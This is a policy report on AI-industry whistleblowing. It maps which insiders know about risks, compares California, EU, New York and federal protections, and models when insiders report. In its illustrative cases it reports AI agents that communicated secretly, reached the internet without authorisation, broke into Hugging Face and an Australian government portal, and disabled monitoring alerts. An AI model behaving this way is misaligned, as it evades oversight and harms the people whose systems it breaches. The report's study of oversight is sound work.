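All the gaps described so far come from particular laws and agreements, which legislators and companies could change. Legislators could extend SB 53 to cover losses of control that injure nobody. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to expand the law's safeguards. With better disclosure and regular inspections, officials might not need tips from insiders at all.

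The dates of the Hugging Face incident allow a rough test of reporting deadlines. If California had required a report within 15 days of any unauthorised internet access by an agent, OpenAI's report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the break-in, counting from the sighting on 26 May. If OpenAI had counted only from the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours, which would have required a report by 30 June if counted from the June alert.

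So a broader reporting duty with a short deadline could have given officials as much warning as a tip, but only if someone at OpenAI had classified the event as reportable. The staff who handled the June alert did not even think it serious enough to stop the test. Tips are still worth having from companies that obey the law, because a company files one report reflecting its official judgement, while a tip can come from the one person on the team who disagrees.

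Inspections would make it harder for a company to choose what officials see. The AI Office can already ask developers for information and for access to evaluate their models, and companies that reject the EU Code may receive more such requests, as Kodama and Chen note. But what inspectors saw would depend on when they arrived. An inspector who arrived at OpenAI on 6 July would have found staff repairing the compromised service and telling its maker about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

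An outside evaluator working at the company every day might have seen all of this. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see unreleased models and compare a company's statements with its records, and they would not depend on the company for a career as employees do.

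How useful embedded evaluators are to a regulator depends on terms that the pledge alone cannot settle. They would need access to security alerts as well as models, and permission to tell officials about a danger without the company's consent. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood to one week of events, and an embedded evaluator could face similar limits. The pledge is also voluntary and covers two companies.

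Embedding evaluators would not really do away with insider reporting. An embedded evaluator would also be an insider who could send a tip to an authority, with more independence than most staff and probably a clearer idea of what matters. An engineer on a team the evaluator never visits might still be the only person who knows that a test was skipped, and could now take the concern to the evaluator as well as to a manager.

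### Dangers that nobody inside has noticed

A harder objection is that neither tips nor compulsory reports can reveal what nobody inside the company has noticed. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, so perhaps no employee could have told the FBI what was happening during the attack.

The intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a clearer case. The state of California dates the agents' access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June 2026, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI reportedly found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, and the press reported the intrusion on 23 September. If those dates are right, nobody at OpenAI could have reported the intrusion before August unless an employee had noticed it without the company knowing. After OpenAI found out, a tip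 could have reached the government at most 10 to 40 days before the company's own disclosure, depending on when in August the company learned of the intrusion.

As models improve, it could take longer for anyone to notice an incident. According to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Employees at an AI company learn about many incidents from its monitoring system, so if an agent can switch that system off, their access to the company's records may give them no advantage over an official.

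The Hugging Face case fits the objection less well than the Medicare case. Different people at OpenAI had noticed the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the takeover of an internal service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how the agents' messages mattered. Much as at Boeing, where employees each knew of separate hazards, the company had more information than any one person could interpret. An authority that received several partial tips might have combined them, but only if the people who had the information had thought it worth reporting.

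Insiders can also report a precursor without knowing of any incident. An engineer may not know what the agents are doing at night but still know that nobody is watching them. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. Nobody could have reported that escape in advance, but someone who worked on the system could have known that an alert would not stop a run. An official could have asked the company to fix that without having to interpret the model.

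Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED after the attack that a focus of the job had been models hacking through infrastructure to reach their objectives. This is some evidence that insiders can foresee a type of accident long before it happens. But Herbert-Voss was recalling this after the event, and an official who received such a general warning would not have known which system to inspect or by what date to act.

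## Which people hold relevant knowledge, and which of them may report

Working in security allowed Herbert-Voss to foresee one type of accident. A colleague in another department might have known the launch date or the test results but nothing about how a model could get through the network. A frontier model passes through training, testing, internal use, release and customer use, and few people follow it through all five stages. Companies publish little about which staff can open which records, so outsiders have to infer what each group knows from its duties and from the few incidents companies have described in detail.

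### People who train, test and guard the models

Safety and evaluation staff usually know most about what a new model can do. They plan the tests, run them on unreleased versions and compare the results with the limits in the company's safety framework. The best proof they could offer is a dated test plan with the results, or a draft system card with the published one, because an official can compare two documents without understanding the model. But after handing over their results, they may not learn who read them or why the leadership approved the release, and they may know nothing about the servers on which another team is training the next model.

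Training and infrastructure engineers can notice a problem earlier. They start the training runs, choose the settings, give agents access to tools and networks, and investigate runs that behave oddly. At OpenAI, the first known sighting of the agents' messages came in May, while the agents were still in training. An engineer can support a tip with run records, configuration files and network logs. These give exact times, but an official may need technical help to read them, and they often contain trade secrets. An engineer without the evaluators' results may know that an agent has gone beyond its limits but not how much damage it could do there.

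The same engineers can look up how much computing a company used to train a model, which outsiders can often only estimate. That number helps determine whether SB 53 applies. The law covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. A month earlier, the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, had described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law.

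Security staff watch for intruders, stolen files and unusual traffic, mostly while the company is using a model internally or after release. Their alert records make good evidence because a monitoring system creates them automatically at a known time. An alert may not show whether a model, an employee or an outside attacker caused the activity. The security team may not know what a model was supposed to be doing. When it does know, as at OpenAI on 27 June, a hacking test can look like an ordinary explanation for suspicious activity.

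### People who decide on a release and describe it

Product managers know the launch date and who pressed for it. Policy staff may read a system card before and after editing, and company lawyers may know why the company decided it didn't have to report an incident to the state. These employees can know how what the company tells others differs from what it has learned, which a technical log doesn't record. They can provide earlier drafts and the messages approving changes. This evidence is useful in California because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

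These staff depend on colleagues for the technical facts. A policy officer may see a paragraph on loss of control disappear from a draft without knowing whether an executive wanted to hide it or an engineer found a mistake in it. A company lawyer may have the clearest evidence that the company hid an incident but be among the least free to reveal it, because lawyers owe their clients a professional duty of confidentiality.

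Executives receive summaries from every stage and can demand more detail, but they rely on what managers choose to tell them. They know which risks the company accepted and what delaying a launch would have cost. An executive who understands a danger can often stop the work without involving an authority, so a tip from an executive suggests that the person has already failed to persuade colleagues.

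Board members see even less of the daily work, but SB 53 requires large developers to update them every quarter on concerns that staff have raised through the internal channel and on the company's response. The Institute for Law & AI counts this requirement among the law's strengths. A written update can prove that directors knew of a concern on a given date, but it can also come too late to prevent harm. If an engineer had used the channel on 26 May, a quarterly update could have reached OpenAI's board as late as the end of August, six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

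### Contractors, evaluators, suppliers and customers

Contractors do some of the work that reveals the most about an AI model's risks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, developers frequently use them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find dangerous behaviour. The San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors in the AI industry often outnumber employees.

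Data labellers write or rate the answers from which a model learns, so they see which harmful answers keep coming back and what the company tells them to reward. Red-teamers see how a nearly finished model fails. Both could give written instructions or transcripts to an official, who could ask a technical body to try the same prompts again. Neither group is likely to learn whether the company fixed the fault, so a contractor may report a danger that the company has already removed, or keep quiet about one, assuming someone has fixed it.

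Outside evaluators can have much wider access, at least to one model for a few weeks. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's Code of Practice lists the system prompt, the training data and earlier test results among the material they may need, in addition to the versions with few safeguards and the records of reasoning described earlier. Earlier results let an evaluator see that a dangerous ability has grown or that a safeguard has stopped working. Evaluators can also offer findings that the company did not write. However, they do not see anything outside the agreed task, including changes the developer makes after the test. They also depend on the developer for future contracts and access.

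Cloud and chip suppliers know how much computing a developer buys. Suppose a cloud company rents a developer 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach SB 53's threshold in about 29 days. Billing records could therefore cast doubt on a developer's claim that it is too small for the law to cover, but they couldn't settle the matter, because the developer may have split the chips among several models or used them to answer customers' questions. A chip maker that only delivers hardware knows even less. Suppliers seldom see what a model is doing, and a developer with its own data centres may have no cloud supplier.

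Business customers mostly learn of problems after release. A bank or a software company that uses a model all day may notice failures that a short test missed. It can record the prompt, the answer, the date and the version, which makes its evidence easy to check. But the customer won't know the cause, or whether the developer had seen the same failure before the launch, which is often what a regulator most needs to find out.

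### What shareholders and lenders can learn

Shareholders and lenders are a poor source of early warning about technical faults, but they can learn about money, timing and the leadership's decisions.

How much investors learn depends on the company and the size of their stake. A small shareholder in a listed company reads the same accounts as everyone else. A large investor in a private company usually negotiates for regular financial statements and a budget, and sometimes for a seat on the board or the right to attend its meetings. Lenders write reporting duties for the borrower into the loan agreement. Delaware law, which governs many American companies, lets a shareholder with a proper purpose demand formal records such as board minutes and the materials that directors received.

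Such papers might show that a company doubled its spending on computing and cut its monitoring team, or that it promised investors a launch date before anyone had planned the safety tests. They might record that directors heard about a risk and accepted it. Any of these could be a precursor, and an official could use it to decide which questions to ask. The papers could later support an engineer's account by proving that the leadership had known.

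A technical fault would appear in board papers only if someone had noticed it in a log, judged it serious and persuaded a manager to put it in a summary, and the summary had reached the board. In July 2026 this process failed well below OpenAI's board, among staff who could see the alerts. An investor who read the board papers on 1 July would have learned nothing about the agents' messages, even if the papers contained no errors. Board papers also describe the previous month or quarter, while the fault may be in a model that is running today.

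Investors have reasons both to report and to stay silent. They lose money if an accident ruins the company, but a tip can immediately reduce the value of their shares. Amendments to SB 53 in September 2025 excluded losses in the value of equity from the harms that can make a risk catastrophic, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill.

Securities law offers a more promising route when a company has misled its investors about safety. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that AI employees may be able to seek protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, if a company breaks securities law when it markets its technology or seeks investment. A regulator would learn more from investors and engineers together than from either group alone, because engineers know whether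 what the company told investors was true.

### Former staff

People who leave a frontier developer keep what they learned there, but that knowledge soon goes out of date. A researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026 could have described how the company usually monitored its tests, but could not have known about the messages in May. Former staff also usually lose access to the files, so they may be able to offer only a detailed account that helps officials decide which records to demand.

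Former employees no longer have a job to lose, though they may still have shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate in September 2024 that departing employees had stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 does not mention this kind of penalty.

### How closed teams reduce the number who understand

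A danger often consists of several facts that are harmless on their own. Before the attack on Hugging Face, someone at OpenAI who knew only about the agents' messages might have thought them a curiosity, and someone who knew only about the hacking tests would have expected suspicious activity.

Suppose three teams of 40 people each know one such fact. If they can all read one another's notes, up to 120 people could put the facts together, but if the teams are closed, perhaps only two senior managers could. If each person who understands the danger has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do, closing the teams cuts the chance of at least one report from over 99 per cent to about 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the example shows how a company can lose most of its potential reporters by restricting information, without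 threatening anybody.

Anonymity also protects insiders less on closed teams. If only four people had access to a result, the company would have only four suspects for an anonymous tip about it. A careful insider might then leave out the details that would let an official check the story.

Companies still have good reasons to restrict access. The EU Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft by insiders, and Kodama and Chen point out that the Code's insider threats include a model that copies itself out of the company's control. Opening every file to every employee would make these threats harder to prevent. The Code also requires companies to allow open internal communication and let staff challenge decisions about risk. A company could try to satisfy both requirements by keeping the model files locked while letting staff in other teams read short descriptions of incidents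 and unexplained alerts.

SB 53 gives companies one incentive to share more with employees. Employees who believe that a critical safety incident has gone unreported may take it to the authorities, so the Institute for Law & AI expects a company to benefit from telling its staff when it has already reported an incident. This incentive covers only incidents the company has recognised, and employees who separately saw earlier signs would still not know about one another.

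### Europe has the widest door

Anyone may write to a regulator, but the rules determine whether the regulator has promised to read the letter and whether an employer may punish the person who wrote it. An insider can have the regulator's promise without being protected from punishment.

The EU AI Office's whistleblowing tool opened in late November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who may use it. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), adds suppliers and people outside the EU. The office invites information about possible breaches of the AI Act and other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. Three staff members receive all the reports. AIWI, which advised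 on the tool's policies, says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

People who use the tool should hear within 14 working days whether the office has the authority to handle their case. The limit for feedback is three months, or up to six in exceptional cases. In the invented example of the skipped test, the engineer might not learn until mid-April, more than two weeks after the launch, that she had written to the right office.

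The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches from retaliation. In January 2026, Pingen wrote that it would cover reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026, the date then set in the Act. AIWI argued that the directive already applied because it covers product-safety laws and the AI Act is one, but the Commission did not promise such protection. The directive covers current and former workers, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information they reported was true, but do not have to prove a breach.

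An engineer in San Francisco can use the EU tool to report a danger, but the directive would protect her only if EU law governed her contract. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so many of the people who know most about their models can report to the EU but can't invoke European law if they lose their jobs.

A promise in the EU Code may offer broader protection. As Kodama and Chen quote it, signatories undertake not to retaliate against "any person" who gives a competent authority well-founded information, acquired in work for the company, about systemic risks. That wording seems to include red-teamers and outside evaluators, and it does not require them to report a breach of law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part of the Code that contains the promise. It is much less certain whether an American contractor could enforce it in court.

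Customers have to complain through channels other than the whistleblower tool. The AI Office has a separate form for complaints about AI systems, but the European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves. Companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model can complain about the model's provider through a different channel. A customer's employee who wanted to stay anonymous would need to show a professional connection close enough to qualify for the whistleblower tool.

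### California and its "covered employees"

The wider of California's two legal protections, which people often overlook, covers every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the power to correct it. Since SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework binding, this includes reports of a suspected failure to follow the framework. The engineer in the invented case would therefore have protection if her company were a large developer, even if she didn't work on the safety team.

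The narrower protection covers reports of dangers that break no law. It applies to "covered employees", defined in FindLaw's text of the statute as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI considers whether a court might include everyone whose work relates to safety or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk. Security staff have a good argument for the wider reading, since some thefts of model files count as critical safety incidents. The argument is weaker for a training engineer whose job description never mentions risk.

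Even a covered employee must have reasonable cause to expect a single incident to cause harm above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count, even if it causes harm above the threshold.

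Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" and would have to prove that the harm was coming. This overstates what SB 53 requires, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it, not proof. The newspaper also overstates the requirement when it compares SB 53 with other laws and says that it offers no protection before harm occurs. But Rosenberg is right about the likely effect on a cautious person. An engineer may be sure that nobody is monitoring an agent but have no idea whether the result would be 5 injuries or 500.

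The bill's original definition was wider. The newspaper reports that early drafts protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, and an earlier analysis by the California Legislature also described contractors as protected. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines. The later official analysis lists "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes, along with a narrower definition of some safety incidents. Governor Newsom's expert panel had recommended that lawmakers cover contractors and third parties.

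Nobody has said publicly who asked for the change. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets if too many people could claim protection. Three business groups, including TechNet and the state's chamber of commerce, objected to any special rule for AI. They argued existing law drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal acts, while researchers may reasonably disagree about what counts as a danger.

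That last objection has some force, because a phrase such as "specific and substantial danger" leaves employees unsure what qualifies, and a company may be accused of retaliation over an honest scientific dispute. But removing contractors doesn't make the phrase clearer. The fear about secrets is also weaker for a report to the Attorney General than for a leak to the press, since the information goes to an official and not to competitors.

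A better argument for the narrow definition is that people who assess risk for a living will send better-informed reports, which the Institute for Law & AI counts as an advantage. Officials would have fewer false alarms to sort. But under a rule that favours risk specialists, the earliest signs can go unreported, because the person who sees them may be someone trying to keep a training run going.

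Contractors may have some protection. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that he is really an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises developers to check their contractors' practices, because California defines employment broadly and can treat two firms as joint employers. A labeller on an outsourcing firm's payroll is also that firm's employee. The general statute does not expressly require the violation to be the employer's own, so she could argue that her firm may not punish her for reporting the developer. None of this protects an outside evaluation firm if the developer stops hiring it.

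### New York and Congress

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked for tips from "anyone with information" about AI technologies that break the law, as quoted in Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, her office's guidance applies to any worker with relevant inside knowledge, and the office accepts anonymous complaints. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* warns companies to expect complaints from current and former employees and from contractors.

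The appeal itself does not protect anyone from retaliation, so workers depend on New York's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law extends to contractors and that a threat of significant harm to one person can be enough. The law is much broader than SB 53, but someone who works in California may have trouble invoking it. The attorney general's office can act most easily on illegal conduct, so officials could have little to enforce if a tip concerns a lawful danger, even when the law protects the person who reported it. The office's new AI unit will at least be able to offer technical knowledge to other investigators, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

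A federal law would apply in every state. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let others steal AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. In the text from Grassley's office, a "covered individual" includes current and former employees and independent contractors. In the text published by the U.S. Congress, the definition of an employer includes any business that pays such a person for work, including contractors and subcontractors. That could include a labelling firm or a cloud company as well as the developer. The definition of a covered individual does not include shareholders or outside directors by name.

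Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the bill the most robust current federal proposal. They point out that federal law has protected government employees under the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it to require a catastrophe. This partly answers the business groups' complaint that such wording is too vague to apply, although those court cases did not involve experimental AI.

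The bill's prospects were uncertain at the end of 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members of Congress were seeking additions to the defence bill that month. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

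The following table shows what each group knows and how the rules apply to it. The European column assumes that EU law governs the person's contract and that the report concerns a breach of the AI Act. In the Californian column, "danger" means a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

| Group | What they can best show | Stage | EU tool and directive | California | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
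| Safety and evaluation staff | Which tests ran and what they found | Testing | Covered | Breaches and, for most, danger | Covered |
| Training and infrastructure engineers | How models behave during runs, and how much computing they use | Training, internal use | Covered | Breaches; danger only if the job includes risk | Covered |
| Security staff | Alerts, intrusions and thefts | Internal use, after release | Covered | Breaches; danger arguable | Covered |
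| Product, policy and legal staff | Launch decisions and changes to public statements | Release | Covered | Breaches; danger only if the job includes risk | Covered |
| Executives | Risks the company accepted | All, mostly in summary | Covered | Breaches; danger only if the job includes risk | Covered |
| Outside board members | What the board knew and when | All, in summary and late | Covered | Not covered | Not named |
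| Red-teamers and data labellers | Harmful answers and written instructions | Training, testing | Covered | Uncertain; contractors generally excluded | Covered |
| Outside evaluators | Independent test results | Testing | Covered if they work for the developer | Not covered against the developer | Individuals covered, firms not named |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Amount of computing | Training, internal use | Covered | Uncertain | Staff arguably covered |
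| Business customers | Failures in daily use | After release | Complaint forms instead | Not covered | Not named |
| Shareholders and lenders | Spending, deadlines and board decisions | All, in summary and late | Shareholders covered, lenders not named | Not covered | Not named |
| Former staff | Practices up to their departure | Any before departure | Covered | Not named | Covered |

Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who recognised the danger before the attack on Hugging Face and told the government. Protection depends partly on the employee's job. A training engineer who saw the agents' messages in May could have relied on California's general statute if she had reason to think that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework. Otherwise she would have had to show that her job included managing risk and that the messages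 gave her reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe.

The on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June had a stronger claim to be covered employees, and they had more information. They would still have needed reason to expect harm on the scale that SB 53 requires. A contractor on the same shift could have seen the same alert but would have had no clear protection in California, only the promise in the EU Code.

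## Models of when insiders report and what a report tells

Legal protection makes reporting less risky, but insiders also consider whether the danger is real, whether officials will do anything about it and what will happen to their careers. Economists and other researchers have put these considerations into formal models. Nobody has measured the inputs for AI companies, so the models can't predict how often AI staff will report. But they can help show what would lead insiders to warn officials sooner, and how much an official can conclude from a tip or from silence.

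### The insider's choice as an inequality

In a simple model, an insider compares what she expects to gain from an external report with what she expects to lose. She reports when

c × a × (M + R) > r × K + L + (1 − c) × W

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Her confidence that the danger is real | Varies |
| a | Chance that the authority acts on a correct report | 30 per cent |
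| M | Moral weight: the most she would pay to stop the danger | $1,000,000 |
| R | Reward for a successful report | $0 |
| r | Chance of retaliation | 50 per cent |
| K | What retaliation would cost her | $200,000 |
| L | Expected loss from a damaged career elsewhere in the industry | $80,000 |
| W | Cost to her of a false alarm, including harm to colleagues | $100,000 |

The left side is the insider's expected benefit, which she gets only if she is right and the authority acts. The right side is the expected cost of retaliation, a damaged career and being wrong. If she is 60 per cent confident, the benefit is $180,000 and the cost is $220,000, so she stays silent. The two sides are equal at 70 per cent. She could become more confident by checking more records, but each week of checking reduces the lead time.

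The confidence she needs before reporting would fall to 47 per cent if the authority acted on half of all correct reports, to 45 per cent if retaliation were abolished, and to 57 per cent if there were a reward of $300,000. Other inputs could change how these policies rank, but each policy would let her report while she was less sure, and therefore probably earlier.

The inequality also helps explain why many people tell a manager first. An internal report is usually less risky for an engineer's career, so an engineer may make one when much less confident that something is wrong.

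### From one insider to a group

Suppose n people know about a danger, and each independently has a chance p of reporting it in any given month. The chance that they all stay silent for t months is (1 − p)^(nt), so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). If p is 2 per cent, an invented figure, 20 people have about a 91 per cent chance of producing at least one report within six months, while five people have about a 45 per cent chance.

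The larger group also tends to report sooner, with an even chance of a first report within about 1.7 months, compared with 6.9 months for the smaller group. At OpenAI, 46 days passed between the first known sighting of the agents' messages and the break-in at Hugging Face. At the invented rate, a group of 20 people would have had a 45 per cent chance of sending a tip in that time, compared with 14 per cent for a group of five.

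Colleagues don't decide independently, however. They have the same managers and lawyers, and they all notice when someone loses a job after complaining. If there is a 50 per cent chance that fear silences all 20, the chance of a report falls from 91 per cent to about 46 per cent, roughly the same as for five independent people. After a year, at least one of 20 independent people would almost certainly have reported, but for the group that fear may silence, the chance of a report can never exceed 50 per cent, however long they have.

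People can also stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. If this cuts each person's monthly chance of reporting from 2 to 0.5 per cent, 20 people are again no more likely to produce a report than five people at 2 per cent. One person's report may encourage others to come forward, which gives officials more evidence but does not bring the first warning sooner.

An official should therefore be careful about treating silence as good news. Suppose the official sees a 50 per cent chance that a company is hiding a serious danger known to 20 insiders, and nobody would report a danger that didn't exist. After six months without a tip, the official should lower the estimate to 8 per cent if the insiders decide independently. If there is a 50 per cent chance that fear has silenced them all, the estimate should fall only to 35 per cent.

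### Leak rates from exposed secrets

A monthly chance of 2 per cent is about 22 per cent a year, far higher than estimates based on real secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked whether thousands of people could keep a secret such as a faked moon landing. He estimated leak rates from three secrets that insiders exposed: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency; the Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI.

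For each case, Grimes assumed that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it was exposed. He then calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with this from the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure. PRISM stayed secret for six years among up to 30,000 people, which gives a yearly rate of about 4 in a million per person. The FBI scandal stayed secret for six years among 500 people, which gives about 245 in a million. Even at the FBI rate, 20 people would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of producing a report within six months.

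Part of the gap arises because Grimes counted the whole staff of an agency, although most of them probably knew nothing. He did this to make his estimates as favourable as possible to people keeping a secret. At the FBI, only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. If he had counted only them, the rate would have been about 0.4 per cent per person a year, and the chance that at least one of 20 people would report within six months would have been about 4 per cent.

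Selection bias pushes the estimates in the opposite direction. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and including those that never did would lower the leak rate. He acknowledges the problem but thinks the real rate is probably higher than his lowest estimate, because he made cautious assumptions elsewhere. Nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets remain hidden.

The estimates also measure the time until a secret came out, which can be much longer than the time until the first warning. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's methods in 1998, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors starting in 1992. Others had raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study before Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. A low leak rate may therefore mean that insiders' warnings were ignored.

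The 2016 formula also has a mathematical flaw. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret and gradually die. The calculated chance that the secret has come out rises to 38 per cent after 29 years and then falls, which is impossible because deaths can't make an exposed secret hidden again. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this error by using a formula that adds up the risk over time.

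Both papers still treat leaks as independent events. *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, a philosophical paper, discusses Charles Pigden's argument that a secret is more likely to come out if the person revealing it would lose little and gain a lot. The leak rate at an intelligence agency, where a leaker may go to prison, could therefore be a poor guide to the rate at an AI company. A new law could also suddenly change the rate at that company.

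### Motives, rewards and false reports

The inequality assumes that an insider benefits from a report only if officials act on it. Heyes and Kapur (2009) allow for other motives in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, where people may report to ease their conscience, to benefit society or to make the employer suffer. For each motive, they work out how readily an authority should follow up reports and how severely it should punish the wrongdoers it catches through them.

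They find that the best policy depends on the motive. In general, an authority should neither impose the heaviest possible penalties nor routinely pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

For example, an engineer who wants to ease her conscience may feel better as soon as she sends the report, so she may not care much whether officials act. One who wants to benefit society may stay silent if a huge fine would ruin a useful company over a small fault. One with a grudge may send a weak complaint if she knows every complaint brings an investigation.

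Beri and Baker found moral motives in at least 26 of the 30 well-known cases they studied, and grudges in at least ten. This supports including moral weight in the model but does not show which policy is best. Someone with a moral motive may want a clear conscience or a safer product, and many people have mixed motives.

Rewards give insiders another reason to report. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who may report it for money. Reporting harms the employee, and a false report has some chance of succeeding. As the harm to the employee grows, the government must offer a larger reward to get reports and deter the employer. Once that harm becomes very large, the best reward is zero, because the harm outweighs the benefit of stopping the violation.

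False reports can weaken deterrence by exposing honest companies to fines. Suppose a company could gain $40 million by breaking a rule, and the fine is $100 million. If lawbreakers have a 50 per cent chance of paying the fine and honest companies never pay it, breaking the rule adds $50 million to the company's expected fines, so the company obeys. If false reports give honest companies a 20 per cent chance of paying, breaking the rule adds only $30 million, so the company breaks it.

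A larger reward can restore deterrence if it increases true reports more than false ones. But when false reports succeed too often, the reward needed would attract so many of them that the best reward in Givati's model is again zero. Rewards are a better choice than police and investigators in the model when the risk of false reports is low enough.

Givati's *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017) applies a similar model to tax and securities law. He argues that rewards should be higher when true reports often fail, and that young start-up employees, who have more future earnings to lose, may need larger rewards than car workers near retirement. Beri and Baker extend this reasoning to AI, where the industry is close-knit and staff who report may give up very high pay. They cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. They add that a reward must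 be smaller than the fine. Otherwise a company and an informant could arrange a violation, collect the reward, pay the fine and split the difference.

Rewards can also encourage delay. *Whistle Blowing* models the False Claims Act, a US law that pays people who expose fraud against the government, and finds a gap between what benefits the informant and what benefits society. That gap could widen if the reward is a share of a fine that grows with the damage, because the informant may then earn more by waiting for the damage to get worse.

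Rewards for reporting may also change how companies behave. Managers may take an internal report more seriously if an employee they ignore could earn a large sum by going to the authorities. But they may also tell their staff less, which would leave fewer people able to recognise a danger.

### How acting on every tip can silence informants

Insiders have more reason to report when an authority is likely to act, but if it acts on every tip, a company can learn from its actions who has reported. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model the interaction between an authority, a potential wrongdoer (an organisation or person), and an insider who can report misbehaviour. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the insider if the authority intervenes.

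Suppose only one engineer knows about a skipped test, and the authority inspects the company if and only if she reports it. An inspection would prove that she reported it. The company can threaten to dismiss her if inspectors come. If the threat works, there is no inspection and the company never has to dismiss her, so it gives up almost nothing to silence her.

Now suppose the authority inspects 75 per cent of companies after a tip and 25 per cent without one. If the company thought there was an even chance that she would report, an inspection makes it only 75 per cent sure that she did. The threat also becomes harder to maintain. Inspectors may come even if she stays silent, and the company must then either dismiss a loyal employee or show that it does not carry out its threats.

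However, the authority leaves a quarter of its tips without an inspection, which would be hard to defend if one concerned a catastrophic danger. Routine inspections of every company would also protect informants, because officials could look into a tip during a visit that would have happened anyway. But the next visit might be months away, and in the invented case of the skipped biological weapons test, the engineer sent her tip only three days before the launch.

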